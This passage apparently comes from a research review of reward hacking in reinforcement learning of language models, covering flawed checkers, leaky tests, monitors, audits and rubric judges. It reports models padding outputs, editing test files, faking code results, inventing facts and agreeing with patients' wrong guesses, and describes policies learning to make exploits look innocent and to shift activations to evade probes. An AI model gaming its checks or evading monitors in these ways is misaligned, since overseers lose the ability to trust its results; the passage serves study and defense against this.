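Under the sufficiency checker, the model padded its explanations, raising the average number of named features from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Under the exact checker, the average fell to about four. In the first run, the sufficiency checker scored the final explanations at 0.940, but their true score was 0.667. The model also padded its explanations under the recall-only checker. Nearly every rollout stated the right decision, so the outcome-only checker saturated almost at once and 137 of its 150 steps had no reward signal.

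The last three checkers did little or no harm. Their scores for explanation quality were often inaccurate, but they usually scored the better of two explanations higher, and GRPO's comparison within a group depends mainly on this ranking.

Judged by final scores alone, 15% noise was about as harmful as the sufficiency checker. The difference between accepting too much and rejecting too much appears only after an adjustment for how badly each checker ranked explanations and how often its reward had any effect. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score under the exact checker minus the true score under the flawed one, and fit

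```
damage ≈ β · s · u
```

Here *s* is the selection error on the training tasks and *u* is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for generous checkers, which scored explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for strict ones, which scored them too low, a ratio of 2.3. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, the formula gives damage of 0.22 for a generous checker and 0.09 for a strict one. The researchers' explanation is that a generous checker rewards a bad habit the model can learn, while a strict one mostly wastes good outputs.

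The direction of this difference is better supported than its size. The ratio comes from 13 runs, and its 95% interval is 1.7 to 7.3. Repeating the experiment with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Changes in the number of trained weights, numerical precision and the length of training did not explain the discrepancy.

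### Why training can survive random errors

A checker that errs at random can still teach a model the right thing. Suppose it accepts correct outputs with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong outputs with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). The average rewards of correct and wrong outputs then differ by

```
J = TPR − FPR
```

GRPO responds only to reward differences within a group, so random errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it as long as J is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in its model of training, these errors then mainly change how long learning takes. When J is zero, training does not favor correct outputs, and when J is negative, wrong outputs come to dominate. The paper's experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

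Slower learning still matters when training stops at a fixed step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the scores from Rad and colleagues' runs at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under a clean checker.

The claim that training tolerates about 20% noise comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all test results for its whole group of rollouts with probability *p*. The clean run passed 89.0% of the tests late in training. Noisy runs came within one point of this up to *p* = 20% and within about two points at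 30%, but did much worse at 40%. With so few problems and runs, the 95% interval at 20% noise extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

This kind of noise is unusually mild. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage, so on average the noise multiplies the advantages by 1 − 2*p*, or 0.6 at 20% noise. If all eight rollouts pass every test, reversal gives all of them zero and there is no update. Reversing a single rollout's reward in that group would give a correct program an advantage of −2.65. When Plesner and colleagues applied 10% noise to individual rollouts or individual test results, the best scores were 86.4% and 85.4%, compared with 90.0% for the clean runs and 89.1% for whole-group noise. The untrained model scored 48.7%. The noise also didn't affect a fixed penalty for answers without a code block, so part of the reward was always correct.

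The same study replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards rose. Plesner and colleagues don't identify an exploit, and they ran each judge only once. They also point out that their random noise does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots.

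### Errors that repeat

A model can't learn anything from a random checker error, because no feature of the output causes it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo 3 7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an error-free checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random noise delayed this progress but had little effect on the final accuracy.

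False positives tied to a particular word did lasting harm. One checker accepted any output that contained "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker. With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but it stopped improving once nearly all its outputs passed. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the result.

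The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how common a phrase was at the start and whether outputs containing it were more often right or wrong. A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse, an extreme case of the decline in Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1. One associated with right answers led to a plateau, and a rare phrase associated with wrong answers faded.

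A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage it did. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and training leveled off early. A version that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse final result, especially for Olmo. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends searching a checker for false positives before training.

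Systematic false negatives were less harmful, even in extreme cases. One checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while Olmo inserted repeated English words that confused the checker's language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, after a longer delay.

The distinction between random and repeated errors also helps explain a dispute over wrong answer keys. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in mathematics training, and performance fell measurably when 20–30% of the recorded answers were wrong. When all of them were wrong, scores on three benchmarks were 8.6 to 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions.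 Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

The wrong keys in the first study came from the model's own mistakes, so each one rewarded a specific answer that the model was likely to give again. A reversed question rewards every wrong answer equally. This may be why it does less harm, but the experiments also used different training methods, which could also explain the difference. The model matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions.

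### Leaky tests in a real dataset

Ordinary unit tests should do serious damage if repetition alone makes an error dangerous, because a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, having preregistered the main analyses before seeing the results. The experiment's two arms used the same 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. One rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps with five seeds per arm and repeated the design with two other models of about the same size.

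For the Qwen model, the leaky original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger test set, but the two arms finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. The upper 95% bound on the loss from the leaky tests was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang scored both arms with the larger test set, which should if anything have favored the model trained on it. However, training improved held-out scores by less than three points in either arm, so there was little improvement for the leaky tests to reduce.

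Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the leaky tests had rewarded but that had failed the extra tests, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. In most of the others, the extra tests or their inputs were at fault. In about one in eight of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program had failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that had failed them.

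Even so, training did not make them more common. Their share of rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same characteristic wrong outputs. Preregistered 800-step runs with the other two models also found no increase. This null result is fairly informative for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more often than not.

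The KL formula implies a similar result because passing outputs keep their relative odds, although these runs had no KL penalty. Zhang concludes that the tests selected for errors the models already made and did not teach new ones. This conclusion is limited to small models and short training runs.

### One wrong answer accepted on many prompts

Zhang's leaky tests and the "python" checker both repeat their errors, but the wrong programs that pass Zhang's tests are specific to one task, while "python" passes on every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference using a 101,706-parameter network that multiplies two digits from 2 to 9. There are 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly.

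For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same wrong answer, without changing the number of errors in the checker. Before training, the right answer had an average probability of 44%, and about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. In GRPO runs with groups of eight, the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all 64 problems had the same one.

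The explanation is that all problems update the same weights. Let V be the share of outputs that pass, assumed equal for every problem, and let *u* be the share of problems that accept a particular wrong answer. Without division by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it does not. If the model gives the answer equally often on every problem, the average advantage is

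```
u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V  =  u − V
```

If 60% of outputs pass, an answer accepted on half the problems gets an average push of −0.1, and one accepted on 90% gets +0.3. The +0.3 push turns negative if the pass rate later exceeds 90%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that problems could not affect one another, it no longer mattered whether problems shared a wrong answer.

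This simple calculation indicates a tendency but does not reliably predict the outcome. A wrong answer can also become more common if the model gives it mostly on problems where the checker accepts it. Higher learning rates sometimes amplified even an answer accepted on only one problem. With a different optimizer, a moderate learning rate and one wrong answer shared by all problems, the average hacked share rose by only three percentage points, and results varied widely between runs.

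Counting a checker's errors can therefore be misleading. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to each. Li and colleagues removed either the shared answer or the 64 specific ones, which eliminated the same number of errors. Final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38.

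Li and colleagues suggest that sharing across prompts could explain why larger experiments disagree, but they have not tested this on a language model. Several results above fit the idea. Listing labels, padding an explanation and writing "python" work on every prompt, and training amplified all three. Zhang's wrong programs, which work only on their own tasks, did not spread, but their share stayed flat, whereas isolated wrong answers in the toy model usually became less common.

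### Exploits that models rarely try

Even a flaw that works every time has no effect if no rollout triggers it. The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when it tried to produce reward hacking deliberately. Its undated report, *Investigating reward hacking*, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed checker, and there is a secure checker for comparison. The exploits range from inserting a certain string in a comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes the expected results. The problem descriptions contain hints.

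The researchers mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried several training methods, settings and mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed, so the gap overstates how often the models hacked deliberately.

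EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without such a request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Reinforcement learning on Qwen would therefore have few examples of exploits to reinforce, even though the model could find many when asked.

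However, Qwen models don't always resist hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit the file that tests its solution. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. In another set of runs, they first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all after the same fine-tuning.

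The results of *Countdown-Code* may differ from EleutherAI's partly because its exploit works on more problems. Editing the test file works on every *Countdown-Code* problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits works only with its own checker. The two projects also used different tasks and versions of Qwen, and neither varied how widely an exploit worked while keeping everything else the same.

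## Tests of ways to find and repair gaps in the checks

In most of the repairs described so far, a developer tightened the rule after noticing filler, radicals or padded explanations in the outputs. Researchers have also tested remedies that do not depend on someone spotting the problem. These include searching a checker for flaws before training, correcting the updates during training, making outputs valid by construction so that the reward does not have to check validity, and adding a grader that can judge content.

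### Searching a checker for false positives

Software testers use *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies fuzzing to checkers, including one for tool calls. A tool call is a short message in which a language model asks another program to do something, such as send an email. In the JSON format, each value in the message follows a named key. The procedure has five steps:

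1. Write tasks with known right answers.
2. Generate many variants of the answers, most of them wrong in a known way.
3. Run each variant through the checker under test and through a stricter one.
4. Save both verdicts.
5. Count the wrong answers that only the stricter checker rejected, grouped by type of error.

Suppose the task is to email Ana about lunch. Here is the right call, followed by two wrong variants:

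```
right call:     {"tool": "send_email", "to": "ana", "subject": "Lunch"}
wrong tool:     {"tool": "search", "to": "ana", "subject": "Lunch"}
repeated key:   {"tool": "send_email", "to": "ben", "to": "ana", "subject": "Lunch"}
```

A checker that looks only for the required keys accepts all three. Also checking the values would still miss the repeated key, because a typical parser keeps only the last recipient and discards Ben. In the paper's experiment, the checker that looked only for keys accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. The table shows how many it accepted as the author added tests.

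| Tests in the checker | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| + the tool is right | 374 |
| + the values are right | 187 |
| + there are no extra keys | 124 |
| + no key appears twice | 62 |
| + there is no text outside the JSON object | 0 |

An even split of 500 cases among the fuzzer's eight error types would give about 62 cases per type, and every drop is close to 62 or three times 62. The numbers therefore reflect the mix of test cases, not how often a trained model would make each error. The final zero also means little, because the same author wrote both the errors and the tests that catch them.

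The results for math-verify, an open-source checker for mathematical answers, are more informative because the author did not plant its flaws. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 right answers. But it could read only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for math-verify, so it might reject right answers in formats that the test did not include.

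Fuzzing requires no model training and runs on an ordinary computer. But it finds only the flaws its author thought to test for, and someone has to decide which variants are wrong. A fuzzer could show that ActivityEditor's validity checks accept eight hours of work for a retired person, but only if the fuzzer's author had already labeled such a day as wrong.

Fuzzing also does not show which flaws a policy will exploit. Sampling from a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within four tries in all 100 trials, for mathematics and for tool calls. The models that EleutherAI trained found exploits much more slowly.

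### Rules that miss right answers, and models that accept wrong ones

Adding tests makes a checker stricter, but does not stop it from rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones on problems from four mathematics datasets. They used labels from GPT-4o, which closely matched human judgments. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right, but the checkers recognized only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset. For example, a rule may not treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems that have more complicated answers.

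One of the three rule-based checkers was math-verify, which had accepted a sixth of the wrong answers in the fuzzing test. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues tested it on ordinary model outputs, whereas the fuzzer's outputs were designed to make it accept wrong answers. A policy's outputs can start out ordinary and become more like the fuzzer's as training rewards wrong answers that the checker accepts.

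To recover the missed answers, the researchers added a small language model that judged only the answers the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid checker and with the rules alone. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 57.3 with the hybrid and to 55.0 with the rules alone. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. The hybrid's lead over the rules was larger, at 3.6 points, on a science dataset where the rules recognized only 47% of right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong language-model checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

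Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better checker. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. But the policy trained with this checker scored 55.6 at best, little better than with the rules alone. They also found that fine-tuned checkers were generally more accurate on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable to reward hacking during policy training.

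In a separate test, every checker that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict was prone to accept nonsense, such as empty characters or garbled text. Checkers that gave only a verdict were more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no hacking. A checker's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation, as Egashira and colleagues also found with their flawed arithmetic checkers.

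### Scanning reward programs for empty checks

Developers who need thousands of different tasks cannot test each checker by hand. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to write 32,112 tasks for models that operate a computer, along with a reward program for each. One agent sets up the computer's starting state and a correctly finished state. Another writes the reward program from the instruction and a view of both states, without seeing the code that produced them. Wang and colleagues separated these roles because a single agent tends to write a reward program that repeats the construction steps instead of testing whether the task was done.

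The system accepts a task only if both setup programs run, the reward is 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state, and the reward program contains none of six forbidden patterns. One of these patterns is paying for a file merely because it exists:

```
forbidden:  if file_exists("report.xlsx"): score += 0.5
allowed:    if file_exists("report.xlsx") and cell("report.xlsx", "B2") == 1200: score += 0.5
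```

The forbidden line has the same weakness as a format reward because it scores an empty file as highly as a complete report. Testing the reward on the two prepared states would not reveal this, because the file is missing from one and complete in the other. Other forbidden patterns include giving a fixed score for success without inspecting anything, and writing a comment that describes a check the code does not perform.

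The scan is automatic and uses almost no resources, but it examines only the form of the code. The allowed line would pass even if the program checked no other cell in the report. Two later filters check for deeper problems. In the first, several language models vote on each task, which removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, a strong model attempts the task, and a judge that sees the final screenshot scores the result independently of the reward program. When the two scores disagree, the reward program is sent back for revision. This comparison can catch a chart that has the right values but no axis labels. The second filter removed another 1,278 tasks that the strong model either could not solve or solved trivially.

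Wang and colleagues trained two models on about a third of the tasks. The smaller model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on a web-browsing benchmark outside the training environments. These gains come from the whole dataset and training method, so they do not show how much the scan contributed.

### Corrections based on audited outputs

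Testing the checks before training can miss exploits that appear only as the policy changes. The training record does not show which accepted outputs are hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct outputs.

Their method, *projected audit correction*, therefore uses audits of accepted outputs. It adds a correction to each update:

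```
correction = −λ · P( gradient of the probability of audited hacks )
```

The negative gradient is the change in the weights that reduces the audited hacks fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the reward is rising. Suppose a model has two weights, the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the audited hacks fall fastest in the direction (−3, 4). P removes (−3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Every accepted output is either correct or a hack, so if the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct outputs.

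The guarantee requires several conditions:

- The checker never rejects a correct output.
- The audits cover every hack that the policy produces.
- The correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push toward hacks.
- Training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps.

Real training violates at least the last condition. The method can also have no effect. If hacks in the two-weight example decreased fastest in the direction (−1, 0), P would remove the whole correction.

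Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task, in which plain GRPO had left only 2.2% of outputs correct. With audits of every accepted output, 97.2% were correct at the end, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited. The second result is more useful because a developer who can audit everything could use the audit as the reward. Partial audits probably worked well here because the prompts encouraged one kind of hack, copying a hint, so the audited hacks resembled the unaudited ones. A task with many unrelated exploits would be harder to handle with partial audits.

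The main drawback is that the method needs labels. In the digit task, a program can supply them because every output is either right or wrong. For a schedule or a molecule, an expert would have to judge a share of the accepted outputs throughout training. Moya and colleagues note that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

### Monitors that penalize or discard suspicious outputs

A *monitor* is an automatic detector that flags likely hacks during training, and it costs less than an expert. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged rollout or use *screening*, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. *Steering RL Training* compared the two methods on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that tested it. Without a monitor, the model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the loophole in every run.

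With a perfect monitor, which correctly classified every rollout as a hack or not, the trained model almost never hacked when a penalty was used and hacked 0.9% of the time when screening was used, compared with 79% without a monitor. It also programmed at least as well as a model trained without the loophole. Monitors can therefore work if they detect hacks reliably.

Realistic monitors did much worse in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The monitors were a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and a language-model judge. With ordinary penalties from either monitor, in most runs the policy still learned to hack. Policies trained against the judge learned to make their exploits look more innocent,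 and policies trained against the probe changed the activations it reads. The earlier work had found no hacking in three runs with a probe penalty, but that probe was trained on examples of the same exploit, while the follow-up's standard probe was trained on other datasets.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A policy cannot learn to exploit random mistakes, whether a monitor or a checker makes them.

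A short calculation shows how accurate a monitor must be to deter hacking. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag cost 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and an honest attempt solves the problem 35% of the time. The average rewards are then

```
hacking:         0.5 + 3 − 0.9 · 3         =  0.80
honest attempt:  0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3  =  1.25
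```

An honest attempt earns more reward than hacking only when the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%. At 70% accuracy, hacking would earn 1.40 and an honest attempt 0.65. A monitor that starts above the threshold can fall below it as the policy learns to evade detection. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, dropped by between 30% and 34%, so switching to a new judge would have recovered only part of the loss.

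A harsher penalty suppressed more hacking but gave the policy more reason to evade the monitor. In the harshest setting, with double weight and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up writing almost only wrong answers. Screening prevented the change in activations but not the hacking, because the policy could still use hacks that the probe already missed. For the judge, screening worked no better than a penalty. Easier training problems reduced hacking, because honest attempts at them succeed more often. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest problems learned to hack, compared with all runs on the hardest.

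Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks by flagging outputs more readily, using easier problems, and choosing a stronger judge or screening with the probe. In one task, the model wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The original judge had not reduced this behavior, but the improved judge reduced it by 86.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, and the improved probe reduced it by 9 points. In the other task, a medical chatbot could gain reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses. Both monitors lowered the rate of this behavior to that of a model trained without the flawed reward. The researchers emphasize that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

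### Schedules that are valid by construction

A developer can write a program that produces or repairs outputs so that they are always valid, instead of rewarding validity. Suppose a policy leaves a gap in one in five schedules with six activities, but never in a day spent at home. A reward for having no gaps then favors days at home. If a program closes the gaps before scoring, every schedule gets the same validity reward, which cancels out when advantages are computed. The policy then no longer gains by writing simpler schedules to avoid gaps.

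*GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to simulate 196,608 residents of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima. For each type of person, the language model scores a short list of possible day plans, such as going to work and then doing errands, but it never writes a schedule. The researchers average repeated scores for each plan and convert the averages into probabilities. The simulator draws a plan using these probabilities and fills in activities and places from fixed lists, subject to feasibility checks. If a plan cannot be carried out, the person goes home and stays there until the next planning time.

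GenWorld takes start times and durations from Japan's survey of time use. After the simulator chooses a gym visit, for example, it draws the length of the visit from the durations that people reported for sports. Like ether0's filter of known molecular fragments, this method relies on a large body of real data instead of limits that a programmer guessed. It prevents absurd durations, such as a half-day school drop-off, unless respondents reported them.

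Two other recent generators divide the work between model and rules differently. In *TrajGenAgent* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a sequence of activities from a person's past days. A fixed workflow then assigns places and times, with a fallback for any step that returns an unusable result. The workflow is fixed because, if the model could call the tools freely, one malformed call early in the day could corrupt everything after it. In *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (Hao, 2026), a model drafts a week's schedule for a whole household. Rules make small repairs and list the remaining conflicts, and the model revises the draft. Unlike ActivityEditor's reward, which scores each person separately, these rules can cover several people at once, for example by requiring an available adult to accompany a child.

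None of these methods guarantees plausibility. A sampled duration can be realistic for the activity but wrong for the person, or fit poorly with the rest of the day. For example, the version of DiaryBridge that enforced consistent trip counts still gave work trips to people without jobs. Repairs can also introduce bias. GenWorld replaces every failed plan with extra time at home, so a strict feasibility check could make the simulated city less active than the real one.

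*TrajGenAgent* tests for some of these problems with two anomaly detectors, one for unusual individual visits and one for changes in a person's overall behavior. A night shift may be normal for one resident and strange for another, and citywide averages would not show the difference. The paper uses the detectors only to evaluate finished schedules. If they were used as a reward, training would push the model to exploit them, as it would with any other learned grader.

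These three generators do not use reinforcement learning, so they do not directly compare enforcing validity with rewarding it. The closest example is MolReasoner, whose policy designed molecules with the wrong parts even though all of them were valid.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

If the remaining problem is plausibility, it makes sense to add a grader that can judge it. LIFT-Train added a language model that checks content, and CALIF added a term for how well a response fits the request. A rubric judge uses a more detailed list of criteria for each prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the response meets.

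Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two different judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured how many all three frontier models rejected.

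| Training judge | Subject | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the later gains with the weak judge were therefore errors. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end.

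Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as if they were stated, or gave credit for the right topic without the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but it costs substantially more to run.

A better judge cannot correct for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with answers from the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows how the ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

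| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should include, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults or on whether the content was true. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria on faults and truth fell slightly. Responses also became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and they trained only once in each setting.

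This resembles the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since adding material makes an answer more complete but less concise. Word-level constraints in instruction following made answers shorter instead.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training with a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program computes how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, the measure closely tracked the frontier models' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. But the measure compares the policy with its own attempts to follow the rubric, so it is unlikely to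 reveal a fault that the rubric does not mention.

Two other papers address judge errors and predictable rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases to study how those biases trigger hacking, and adds an automatic detector that works from the training outputs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores all rollouts for a prompt on the remaining criteria. A fixed template that satisfies the full rubric then gets a high reward less reliably. But this method cannot add missing criteria, so a medical rubric that never penalizes false claims would still not penalize them.
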